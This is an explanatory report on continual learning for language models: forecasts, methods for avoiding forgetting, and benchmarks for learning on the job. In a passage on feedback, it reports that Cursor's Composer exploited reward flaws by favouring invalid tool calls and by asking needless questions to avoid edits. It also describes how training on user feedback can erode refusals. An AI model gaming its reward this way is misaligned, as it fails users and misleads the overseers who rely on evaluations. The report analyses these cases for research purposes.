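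The lifetime figure is a rough guess. Besides computation, thousands of lifetimes of practice require thousands of lifetimes of experience, which developers have for text but not for most jobs. Greenblatt believes that sample efficiency is improving, but Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, suspects that developers have mainly supplied more and better data.

### Sorting the remaining gaps

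*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) considers how much work would remain after continual learning. It goes through the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points under the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, and estimates whether each one needs "business-as-usual" work, a "standard breakthrough" or a "paradigm shift". Business-as-usual work means incremental research and engineering. A standard breakthrough is about as large as the step to the first reasoning models in 2024, and a paradigm shift is on the scale of pretrained transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Khoja helped write the definition and Hendrycks contributed heavily to the article, so the article is not an independent check on the definition.

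| Gap in GPT-5 | Evidence in October 2025 | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | 70.8% on a spatial test, up from GPT-4o's 43.8%; people average 88.9% | Business as usual |
| Intuitive physics | Best models barely better than chance | Business as usual |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Top models do 15 to 40 points better when pattern puzzles come as text instead of images | Business as usual |
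| Hearing | A start-up's voice models beat those of the leading developers | Business as usual |
| Speed | Slower than people at some visual, audio and computer tasks | Business as usual |
| Working memory | 59.7% on a spatial navigation test, up from GPT-4o's 38.8%; still below the human average | Business as usual |
| Memory retrieval | False answers to over 30% of a set of factual questions; Claude models give far fewer | Business as usual |
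| Memory storage | Score of zero | Standard breakthrough |

They think probably none of the gaps requires a paradigm shift to close. Khoja gives a 50 percent chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

The evidence for these verdicts is uneven. Khoja and Hiscott point to large gains between two models in visual reasoning and working memory. For intuitive physics, they show no gain and only expect that general progress will help. They are least sure about memory storage, and knowing that a problem needs one breakthrough isn't enough to predict when it will come.

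Khoja and Hiscott attribute models' weakness in on-the-spot reasoning more to perception than to logic. Models were still below human level on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but an engineer found that they did much worse when the same puzzles were made larger, a change people would hardly notice.

Progress in computer use suggests that "business as usual" does not necessarily mean "soon". Despite the gains Amodei cited, Patel's June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast describes this progress as much slower than in coding and mathematics, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. A thousand copies of a model can practise on identical copies of a program, but Amazon would block a thousand agents rehearsing the same purchase, so developers have to build imitation websites, which takes a lot of labour. The predicted breakthrough in memory storage had not clearly arrived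 by mid-2026. Nobody can check the forecast for the total score against newer models, because the framework's website had no scores for them by August.

### What pooled learning would add

Patel expects AI to become much more valuable once models learn on the job, because copies of a model could share what they learn. One copy could work as an accountant and another as a paralegal, and the model could combine their lessons. In effect, one system would learn every job in the economy. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" in his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He thinks the system might become superintelligent quite quickly, even if AI doesn't write better AI and algorithms don't improve further.

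Patel describes one way this might work, which he credits to the researcher Beren Millidge. Specialized agents would do jobs and return what they learned to a central model, which would train on all of it in batches. Ten thousand copies working for one month would accumulate more than 800 years of experience.

Much of that experience might not be worth sharing. Patel himself argues that continual learning is necessary because jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace, such as recognizing a cell on slides that one laboratory prepares in its own way. The more specific a skill is to one laboratory, the less it helps an agent in another. Pooling should help most with skills that many workplaces share but nobody has written down. Even then, the thousandth copy doing the same job will mostly encounter situations that earlier copies have already encountered. Greenblatt adds that if learning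 efficiently takes a lot of computation, the rise to superintelligence might not be rapid.

The jump also depends on a fairly complete solution. In December 2025 Patel expected continual learning to arrive gradually and rivals to soon copy the first company to make progress, so he did not expect that company to pull far ahead. He can predict an intelligence explosion and still expect to be naming new gaps in 2030 because he expects only a partial version of continual learning by then.

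Others who think forgetting is solvable disagree about what would be left to solve. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* says the path to AGI may be shorter than expected if current techniques scale and "no other major obstacle emerges". Sutton, on Sequoia Capital's podcast, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" but estimates that language models are about a quarter of intelligence, so in his view most of the work would remain after a cure. Comparing a language model to a patient with amnesia can mislead here, because a patient who recovers has the rest of a human mind to use the new memories, while a model might still lack some of those abilities.

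### A worked example

A short calculation shows how the claims combine. All the numbers here are illustrative. Choose a year, call the missing ability X, and let

- q be the chance that transformative AI needs X
- p be the chance that X arrives in time
- s be the chance that transformative AI follows by the chosen year if X is necessary and arrives
- r be the chance that transformative AI comes by then if X is unnecessary.

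The forecast is q·p·s + (1−q)·r. With q = 0.6, p = 0.3, s = 0.6 and r = 0.3, the first term is 0.108 and the second is 0.12, which gives about 23 percent. Once observers see X, p becomes 1, which raises the first term to 0.36 and the forecast to 48 percent.

The increase is q·s·(1−p), so it is large only if X is probably necessary, few other obstacles remain, and people did not already expect the gap to close. Changing one number at a time shows how much each matters.

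| Case | Before X | After X |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 23% | 48% |
| X is probably unnecessary (q = 0.2) | 28% | 36% |
| Nearly everyone expects X (p = 0.9) | 44% | 48% |
| Much else would remain (s = 0.2) | 16% | 24% |

Learning that X would not arrive by the chosen year would also change the forecast. The starting forecast would fall from 23 to 12 percent, while the forecast of someone with q = 0.2 would fall only from 28 to 24 percent.

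The formula assumes X is either necessary or irrelevant, but an unnecessary ability can still speed up progress, in which case r should rise too. It also doesn't account for when X arrives, though a breakthrough ten years before the deadline leaves more time for the remaining work than one in the final month. Finally, it assumes X is a cause of transformative AI, whereas in Kokotajlo's account automated research produces X. Seeing X would then be strong evidence that transformative AI was close, but the automated coders would have been an earlier sign.

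Gaps may also close together. Suppose advanced AI needs three abilities and each has a 50 percent chance of arriving in time. If they are independent, the chance of getting all three is 12.5 percent, and it rises to 25 percent once one arrives. If all three depend on a single discovery, the chance starts at 50 percent and rises to 100 percent once one arrives. Sutskever's view that poor generalization lies behind many failures is closer to the second case, while a narrow trick that improved only memory would be closer to the first.

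Gaps that nobody has listed are harder to allow for, because a forecaster can estimate s only from known problems. If an unlisted problem lowers the true value of s to 0.2, a forecaster who uses 0.6 will, after X arrives, put the chance of transformative AI at 48 percent instead of 24 percent.

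## How a deployed model could keep learning

Developers could already update a model's weights after every conversation, using much the same software that trained it. They keep the weights fixed partly because a careless update can damage the model's existing abilities, and partly because a fixed model is easier to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, which means safety testers examine the same model that users later receive. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told IBM's news site that static weights also build customers' trust, since people expect a model that worked yesterday to work today.

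### What an update can change

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, describes every kind of learning after release with one rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights and s is whatever the system stores outside them, such as notes or saved procedures. The experience e can include conversations, the results of actions, corrections and scores. U is the procedure that uses θ, s and e to update the weights, the store or both, and n counts the updates.

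In most current products, U changes only the saved state s, not the model's weights θ. For example, an assistant might save a note about a user's preferred spelling. Patel's writing correction was lost because it changed neither s nor θ.

The store can also support changes to the weights by holding old training examples or a record of which weights matter most to existing abilities.

| Route | What goes in (e) | What changes |
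|---|---|---|
| Notes and retrieval | Conversations and documents | s only |
| Replay | New data mixed with old | θ |
| Penalties | New data | θ, but less where old abilities depend on it |
| Added or sparse weights | New data | A small part of θ, often a new part |
| Test-time training | The input the model is working on | Part of θ, often only until the next input |
| Nested Learning | Incoming text | Different parts of θ at different speeds |
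| Self-written training data | Text the model writes about new material | θ |
| Continual backpropagation | An unbroken stream of experience | θ, including new random units |
| Fine-tuning on deployment data | Users' reactions | θ, usually for all users at once |

### How an update erases an old ability

Catastrophic forgetting can occur in a model with only two weights. Suppose the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the results. In its old task, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the correct answer is 2, which the model gives when both weights are 1. In a new task, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct answer is 3, but with the same weights the model answers 1.

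Training on the new task raises the first weight, the only one that affects that task's answer, until it reaches 3. The new answer is correct, but the old task now gives 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2. The new data contained no examples of the old task, so the training software could not measure this error. The model could have done both tasks with weights of 3 and −1.

In a large language model, billions of weights contribute to many abilities at once, so an update for one ability can disturb others. Researchers described this problem in neural networks in 1989. Khurram Javed says on Sequoia Capital's podcast that updating a whole model on a single example harms its previous knowledge. He says this is why companies that update models on user interactions combine examples from many people.

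*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces some of the damage to a model's output embeddings, the numbers it uses to score each possible next token. In experiments that froze different parts of language models during training on new text, forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings of tokens that rarely appeared in that text. When a model learns to predict one token, it also learns to make all the others slightly less likely, so a token that never appears is always pushed down. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, rescales adjustments by their recent size, which turns these small but constant pushes into full-sized steps.

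A small change to the algorithm removed 39 to 68 percent of the forgetting in seven stable tests, on models with up to 12 billion weights, without impairing the new learning. Repairing the affected numbers after training recovered less than 5 percent. The change to the algorithm helps mainly when the new text lacks much of the old vocabulary, as when a model trains on another language. It would help less when an update teaches a different skill in familiar words.

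*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting one fact at a time. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on twenty made-up facts one after another, without resetting the weights in between. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked the model new questions, such as how to make solid Zorvathine liquid.

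When the training data for each fact repeated one statement in two formats, the final model correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen facts. With 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, it correctly answered 46 percent. In a follow-up test, whether the model retained a fact depended much more on how the researchers taught the next ten facts than on how they taught the fact itself. Retention was 44 to 48 percent when the later facts came with varied examples and 8 to 9 percent when they came as repeated statements.

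Some forgetting may be a failure to use information that is still in the weights. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. Training had originally made the statement of that fact more probable, and a median of 69 percent of that increase remained.

These measurements partly answer *Continual Learning*, a commentary on the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues. It argues that nobody can forecast continual learning because its score is zero and shows no trend. Forecasters can track retention after twenty updates, although so far it has been measured only in small models and on simple facts.

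### Replay and penalties

Replay mixes old examples with the new ones. In the two-weight model, training on both tasks together leads to weights of 3 and −1, and the model doesn't forget the old task. With larger models, the old examples can be hard to get. A company adapting someone else's open model usually doesn't have the original training data, and a small sample may leave out abilities that nobody thought of. Some researchers have the model generate its own practice examples instead.

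Replay still helps when data is available. In one test in *A Deafening Silence*, which used a Qwen model and Korean text, combining replay with the altered training algorithm removed 79.8 percent of forgetting. *CLaaS* (2026) applies replay to deployed models. It stores a model's experience in a buffer and reuses it for reinforcement learning, so that the model learns more from each interaction.

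Penalties do not require the old data during the new training. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. After the model learns task A, the method estimates how important each weight is to that task. While the model learns task B, the training software minimizes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on the new task, θ*_A,ᵢ is the value of weight i after task A, and Fᵢ is the weight's estimated importance, roughly how strongly the model's predictions on task A respond to a change in it. λ sets how strongly to protect the old task. The penalty for changing a weight increases with its importance, so unimportant weights can change freely.

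The penalty treats each weight separately, so in the two-weight model it misses the solution in which a change to the second weight offsets a change to the first. Both weights are equally important to the old task, so each has F = 1. If the new task's error is half the squared difference from the correct answer and λ is 1, the first weight settles at 2 and the second stays at 1. The model then answers 2 on the new task, where the correct answer is 3, and 3 on the old task, where the correct answer is 2.

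Newer methods can penalize changes in a model's answers instead of changes in its weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests one called self-distillation fine-tuning, which trains the model on a new task while pulling its output towards that of its previous version. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on tool use, then financial questions, then biology, with 500 examples of each. Of the eight methods they compared, only this one finished at or above the original model's score on all three tasks.

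The same tendency to keep old answers becomes a problem when those answers are out of date. The paper also used monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 to test whether a model could replace facts that had changed. Distillation methods did poorly. A form of reinforcement learning adapted better, but it was sensitive to errors in the reward. A method that does well on a test of forgetting may therefore do badly at the updating a job requires.

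### Adding weights instead of changing them

Another way to protect old weights is to keep them fixed and train new ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this by adding a small correction to the model's large tables of weights. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can represent its correction as the product of two smaller tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 percent of the original.

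John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines Lab, found in 2025 that LoRA, which trains only the correction, works as well as training all the weights in most cases where developers refine a trained model, according to *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. Mind Lab, a Chinese laboratory, used LoRA for Macaron V1, which it released in July 2026. The model has a fixed base of 744 billion weights and four additions of 1 billion each, for conversation, acting as an agent, programming and building user interfaces. To teach it something new, the laboratory can train another addition without changing the base.

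Keeping the additions separate prevents one from overwriting another, but the system then needs a way to choose or combine them, and a lesson in one does not automatically improve the rest. Merging them into the main weights makes the model forget again. O'Neill and colleagues used LoRA for their main experiment and merged each addition before starting the next, and retention stayed below 50 percent even with their better training data. They also tried penalizing overlap between successive additions, which reduced it by more than half. Accuracy on questions that required applying or combining earlier facts was 46.7 percent with the penalty and 44.4 percent without it, too small a difference to establish a benefit.

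LoRA also has less capacity for large changes in skill. Transformer compares it to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can correct a recipe but are an awkward way to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. A related approach, sparse memory fine-tuning, updates only the few memory slots that the new text activates.

### Learning while processing an input

Test-time training (TTT) adjusts a model's weights while it works on an input. It doesn't need labeled answers, because the model can train on the input itself, for example by predicting its next part. This is continual learning only if the system keeps the changes. In-place TTT, one of the methods compared in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, resets its weights between inputs. Its scores stayed largely flat or fell in the sequence of three tasks.

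Google's Titans design, from December 2024, puts the changing weights in a small memory module beside a fixed main model. The module updates when it receives surprising input, recording new information without changing the main model.

Google extended this idea in Nested Learning, published in November 2025. Nested Learning treats a network as a set of learning processes inside one another, each updating at its own frequency. Fast parts handle the immediate context, slower parts store longer-lasting patterns, and the deepest layers stay mostly fixed. Google built a prototype called Hope on this principle, starting from Titans.

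Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer and several alternatives, and it answered common-sense questions more accurately. Google also reported that Hope beat rival designs at finding a small piece of information in a long document. These are useful results for a new design, but none of the tests measured whether a released model gets better at a job over several months. Goodhart thinks spreading updates over different timescales could reduce interference with earlier learning, but he told IBM's site that the results do not solve the problem of forgetting.

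### Models that produce their own updates

A model can also help create the data for its next update. In SEAL, a method Adam Zweiger and colleagues described in June 2025, a model writes training examples and is then trained on them. O'Neill and colleagues found that varied examples of a fact were much more useful than repetition, which may help explain why this could work. Their examples, however, came from Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model than the one being trained.

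They also tested a way for a model to teach itself. One copy, the teacher, had the new fact in its prompt, and another copy learned to match the teacher's responses without seeing the fact. This resembles the role that Karpathy gives to sleep. When the learner trained on answers the teacher had written in advance, it later answered 13 percent of questions about earlier facts correctly. When it practised on its own answers, with corrections from the teacher, it answered 27 to 31 percent correctly. Training directly on the varied examples still did better, at 46 percent.

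The most direct approach is to let a model edit the weights. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had raised a small model's score on a maths test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent by changing 0.016 percent of its weights. Astra was repairing a known bug, and Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* points out that the models it edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved in the work, thinks Astra could probably do this only because its training data included earlier experiments by people.

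*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a preprint released two weeks later, describes the model that raised its own maths score. According to The Rio Times, eight sessions produced three edits, and the model withdrew its attempt in the other five. The edits raised the score by 6.6 points, 4.0 points and a statistically insignificant 0.5. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. Each session started with thousands of graded maths problems to practise on, which few jobs provide. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can find useful changes to its weights than that it can learn from ordinary work.

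### Continual backpropagation

Sutton and Javed want to change the training algorithm. Backpropagation, the standard method, calculates how each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Sutton argues that backpropagation depends on the variety in a network's random starting weights and gradually uses up that variety. A network that trains for long enough may then struggle to learn anything new, which is a different problem from forgetting what it knows.

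Continual backpropagation, which Sutton and his colleagues published in *Nature*, keeps adding new units with random weights. Ordinary backpropagation then tests whether they are useful. To prevent forgetting, Sutton would also give every weight its own learned step size, which controls how far that weight moves in each update. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would substantially change only a few weights.

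Javed doesn't think developers can simply apply these methods to an existing language model. The network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else, so developers would need to train a new model from scratch. Sutton hopes to combine the two ideas "in the next couple years". He and Javed gave no results for large language models, so his promised cure for forgetting is still a prediction at that scale.

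### Training on deployment data

Companies have made the most practical progress with repeated fine-tuning. Cursor uses it for its suggestion tool, Tab, and its coding agent, Composer. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect data for the next. The retrained Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a similar cycle for Cursor's agent, which takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, checks the new version for serious regressions and releases it if the results are good. In a comparison test with users, the agent's edits stayed in their code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied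 replies fell by 3.13 percent and delays fell by 10.3 percent. The gains are modest and the company measured them itself, but they show that a commercial product can learn from use.

Both models still learn from all users at once rather than from one employer. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organizations. But the current method relies on large batches, because the feedback is noisy and a small batch may not show which changes helped. A single customer would not supply batches that large.

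It is also debatable whether Composer is a frontier model. Cursor built version 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 outperformed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their lower reasoning settings in a comparison of coding agents. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* found no frontier model that learns by updating its weights during use. In November 2026 the start-up Noeri still described current models as frozen after training, though it sells an alternative and so has reason to stress this.

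Other companies are building the tools. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open model with 975 billion weights, for customers to fine-tune. UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round* describes a service that retrains open models on feedback from a customer's own application. The legal AI company Harvey and the financial AI company Rogo already use the service.

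Such specialized models may be easier to keep updating than general ones. Baseten (2026), a company that hosts models, argues that forgetting in a medical coding model is a local problem, while an update to a general model can affect every subject it covers. If so, the first convincing examples of continual learning may come from narrow products, and they would not necessarily show that general models can do the same.

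### Cost, privacy, feedback and safety

Giving every customer their own copy of a large model would be expensive. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 744 billion weights takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and the provider would need to load a customer's copy to answer their requests. Adding 1 billion weights to a shared model takes up only 2 gigabytes per customer. Fireworks AI already serves hundreds of LoRA additions on one shared base model and selects among them for each request, so cost is a serious obstacle mainly for updates that change the whole model.

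Separate additions would also help with privacy. Language models can memorize parts of their training data, so a shared model that learns from one company's code might reveal it to another. A provider can delete a stored document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove harmful information from a model's weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes. The same is true of a trade secret or a medical record. If the information is in one customer's addition, the provider can delete the whole addition, but the customer loses everything else in it.

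Feedback can also reinforce bad behaviour, even without hostile users. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool. Failures on those examples never counted against Composer, so training favoured invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, Composer began asking unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, since the reward did not penalize it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

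Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to sustain, because people complain when the work doesn't get done. That is plausible for broken code, but people may not complain about behaviour they like, such as flattery. In a related example from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a model refuses a request, the user explains that it is for legitimate security work, and the model then helps. If most such users are honest and satisfied, training on their reactions could gradually make the model refuse less often, even when a user is lying.

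Safety tests run before the release would not show this change. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so an update can weaken it by accident. A model can also gain dangerous knowledge from legitimate users, such as security researchers who discuss ways to break into software. Testing each new version helps, but a five-hour update cycle leaves little time for outside experts, and the version they test might be replaced before they finish their report.

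The initiative suggests limiting how far a model can drift from the version evaluators tested, and evaluating it again if it exceeds the limit. It also suggests keeping the parts that learn separate from those responsible for safe behaviour. Both proposals depend on methods that researchers have not fully developed. Noeri's approach is to explain every change and send it to a person for approval, which would be slow for a model that learned from every conversation.

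*In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats the loss of certification as a bigger drawback of updating a deployed model than the computing power required. Test reports, security reviews and outside approvals all apply to one particular file of weights, so replacing that file makes them out of date. The paper proposes a way for a compressed model to keep learning without changing the file its developer released. This could simplify record-keeping and make it easier to return to the original. But if the model has learned anything, it will give some answers that the evaluators didn't see, so it would still need new safety tests.

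## Testing whether a system learns on the job

To detect learning on the job, testers need to know how the same system would have done on the same task without its earlier experience. A good score on a series of work tasks is not enough, because a strong model might have answered the fortieth question about a company's database just as well on the first day. A rising score can also mislead, since the later questions may be easier.

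Testers can find out whether a system learns on the job by running it twice. In one run it keeps what it has stored from earlier tasks, and in the other they erase its history before each task. Testing only whether the system can recall old conversations would not show whether its work improves.

### Measuring the gain

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, express the difference between the two runs as a normalized gain:

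gain = (reward with history − reward without history) / (maximum reward − reward without history)

The reward is the system's average score, and the denominator is how much room it had to improve. Suppose the maximum is 1. A system that scores 0.40 without history and 0.55 with it has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25 percent. Another goes from 0.70 to 0.75, a gain of 0.05 out of a possible 0.30, or about 17 percent. The second system scores higher in both runs but learned less. The gain is negative if a system does worse with its history than without it.

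The measure becomes unreliable near the maximum. A rise from 0.95 to 0.96 counts as a gain of 20 percent, but a difference that small could easily be chance. A system can also have a high gain and still perform poorly. On a disease-forecasting task in the benchmark, one of the twelve systems had both the highest gain and the lowest score. Its total rose from −1.58 without history to −0.78 with it, but it could have scored zero by giving every group of patients the average survival rate. Asawa and colleagues therefore report the reward alongside the gain.

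### Giving the system something to discover

The gain measures learning only if the tasks contain something useful that the model could not have known from training. For their June 2026 benchmark, Asawa and colleagues accepted a task only if first attempts would fall well short of the maximum, its parts shared a hidden structure, and the early parts revealed information that would help later. Two or three specialists then checked that each task resembled real work.

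| Task | Length | What a system can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs | 19 bugs in two code libraries | Where the main code and its tests are |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones |
| Forecasting survival from a fictional disease | 20 datasets from five studies | Which patient traits matter in every study |
| Querying a database | 40 questions | What the tables and columns mean |
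| Playing poker | 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed strategy |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates by product and city |

The database holds Amazon product reviews, and the researchers made it confusing in realistic ways. They shortened column names, so "price" became "prc", and stored electronics prices in cents but all other prices in dollars. For each question, a system may run up to 15 exploratory queries. A correct answer scores the fraction of the 15 left unused, and a wrong answer scores zero. One question is how many verified purchases the electronics data contains. A system that remembers the right table and column needs one query and scores 14/15, or 0.93, while a system with no history needs two or three queries.

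After question 20, the database changes. A new column contains updated electronics prices, but the old column remains, so a query that uses the old one runs without an error and returns outdated prices. The musical instruments data gets a new table of product attributes, while the old table stays under another name with some rows missing. A system that has learned the database well must notice that some of its knowledge is wrong and replace only that part.

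To earn the maximum reward of 1.0 on this task, a learner would have to answer all 40 questions correctly without making any queries. No learner could do that, because some answers are counts that have to be looked up. A gain of 25 percent is therefore more than a quarter of what a perfect learner could achieve.

### Plain context and dedicated memory

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved the highest overall gain, 25.4 percent, with its entire history left in the context window. Asawa and colleagues compared this simple setup with several memory systems. With a notepad, the model writes notes that are included in its input at the next step. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a playbook that it updates after each item. The comparison also included Claude Code, with its automatic summaries.

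| System | Model | Gain | Reward | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $38.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.5 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14.3 |

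On the reward column's common scale, zero is GPT-5.4's score without history and 100 percent is the maximum. The notepads and ACE did clearly worse than plain context on reward. Whether Mem0 did worse is less clear, because it matched plain context on gain and their margins of error on reward overlap. Claude Code's gain is also within the margin of error of the top result.

A more capable model did not always learn more. With plain context, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4 percent, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2 percent. These are averages, and results varied widely between tasks. Claude Code gained 65.1 percent on the sales forecasts and 43.6 percent on the database, but it scored lower on the disease forecasts with history than without. In poker, five of the twelve systems won less on average with their history. The worst case was Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad, which won about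 115 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes) over 120 hands, compared with 317 when it remembered nothing.

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) also found little advantage in a dedicated store. The test has 100 tasks in each of five fields: healthcare, law, mathematics, finance and office work. The tasks get harder and often need abilities the agent has practised in earlier ones. After each task the agent receives feedback and may write or revise "skills", or saved instructions for later use. Working through the sequence raised the average score in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, compared with starting afresh on every task. The mean improvement was 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1.

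To test whether the saved skills were responsible, the researchers ran a third version in which the agent kept its history and feedback but could not write skills. They compared the three versions on two models in three fields, counting only tasks with valid answers. The average score was 0.469 with no history, 0.585 with history alone and 0.582 with history and skills. Adding skills tended to raise scores on questions with one exact answer but usually lowered them on open-ended ones.

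Some of the improvement may have little to do with the subject matter. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex raised its score on exact-answer questions from 0.321 to 0.857, with or without saved skills. It might have learned some medicine from the feedback, but it might also have learned which answer format the grader accepted. Employees have to learn their employer's formats too, but that is a smaller achievement than learning to diagnose patients.

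Plain context also has an advantage in tests this short because much of the history fits in the window, whereas months of work might not. These results therefore show only that current versions of dedicated memory add little on short jobs, not that dedicated memory is useless on long ones.

### Repeating a task and starting a new one

An agent that improves only when an old task comes back is much less useful than one that also gets better at new tasks. *Learning on the Job* (July 2026) provides evidence mainly about repeated tasks. In it, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem tested Spark, a memory system from their employer, The Memory Company. An agent handled each of 97 requests from simulated bank customers four times and could search about 700 policy documents. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout.

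One version of the agent kept nothing between attempts. A second was told after each attempt whether it had succeeded, and saved a rule about what to do or avoid in that situation. A third was also given the correct sequence of actions whenever it failed. Mistral Large, an open model, succeeded in 6.4 percent of attempts without memory, 10.3 percent when told only whether it had succeeded, and 17.0 percent when also given the correct actions. Providing the correct actions raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, from 24.8 to 39.7 percent.

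Which model looks like the better learner depends on the measure. With corrections, Mistral's success rate rose to 2.6 times its starting rate, and Sonnet's rose to 1.6 times. But the normalized gain, which is the share of the gap between the starting rate and perfect performance that a model closes, was 11 percent for Mistral and 20 percent for Sonnet. Ratios favor a system that starts near zero, because even a small gain is a large multiple of its starting rate.

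The test ran through all the requests once before repeating any, so by the end of the first round the memory held lessons from most of the other requests. Yet the first-round results were about level with the baseline. Sonnet solved 26 requests with memory and 22 without, a smaller gap than we should have seen if the lessons helped with new requests. By the fourth round it solved 48 with memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest that lessons did not carry over because each request depends on a different rule. That may be right, but it means the improvement came from seeing the same requests again.

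The researchers also consider whether the memory merely stores answers. They argue that it does more, because the simulated customer's conversation varies each time and one model's rules helped the other. Mistral reached 28.9 percent with the rules Sonnet had saved, better than with its own. The rules are evidently general enough for another model to apply in a new conversation, but both models faced the same 97 requests. The researchers also ran each version only once, with feedback that was always correct, whereas real customers and managers sometimes give wrong feedback or none.

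In November 2026, Qin, Deng and colleagues tested new tasks directly in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They gave five agents sequences of three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks. The problems fell into nine families, and the agents had 30 minutes for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from earlier problems, while another started with nothing.

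The researchers tracked the quality of each agent's best solution so far and averaged it over the 30 minutes, so a good solution counted for more if it came early. On a 100-point scale, experience added between 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 21.3 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Experience mostly helped the agents find good solutions sooner. A quarter of the way through, the experienced agents led by an average of 24.0 points, but by the deadline the average lead was 1.2 points and only two of the five were still ahead.

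Experience evidently helped the agents start faster. Kimi K3, for example, produced its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner. The smaller gains are less certain, because three repetitions with GPT-5.6-Sol differed by up to 7.14 points, more than that agent's average gain of 6.1. An employer would value a faster start, but an agent can start faster by reusing old code without understanding the problem any better.

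Qin and colleagues tested this by comparing agents given lessons that an agent had written about the relevant problems with agents given shuffled lessons or none. The relevant lessons changed the agents' first solutions and how they searched for better ones, but did not consistently improve the final result. Keeping a useful lesson therefore appears to be a separate ability from using it well.

### Linked assignments without a baseline

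*Continual Learning Exam*, released in October 2026, comes closer to professional work. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 "ladders", each with five linked assignments from one job. In one ladder, an engineer's team uses an old version of a computer chip's core design. The agent lists the fixes the team is missing, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review and then writes a notice to customers about the known faults. Several assignments depend on findings from earlier ones.

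An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and levels it never reaches count as failures. Its weights stay fixed, but it can keep notes and skills from one ladder to the next. Each of 17 systems took the exam twice. In the first run, it had one chance at each level. In the second, after a failure, it was told which category of requirements it had missed and could try once more.

Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 42.2 percent of levels in the first run and 47.7 percent in the second. In the second run it completed 28 ladders, or 23.3 percent. Across all 17 systems, the median improvement from feedback and a retry was 5.3 percentage points.

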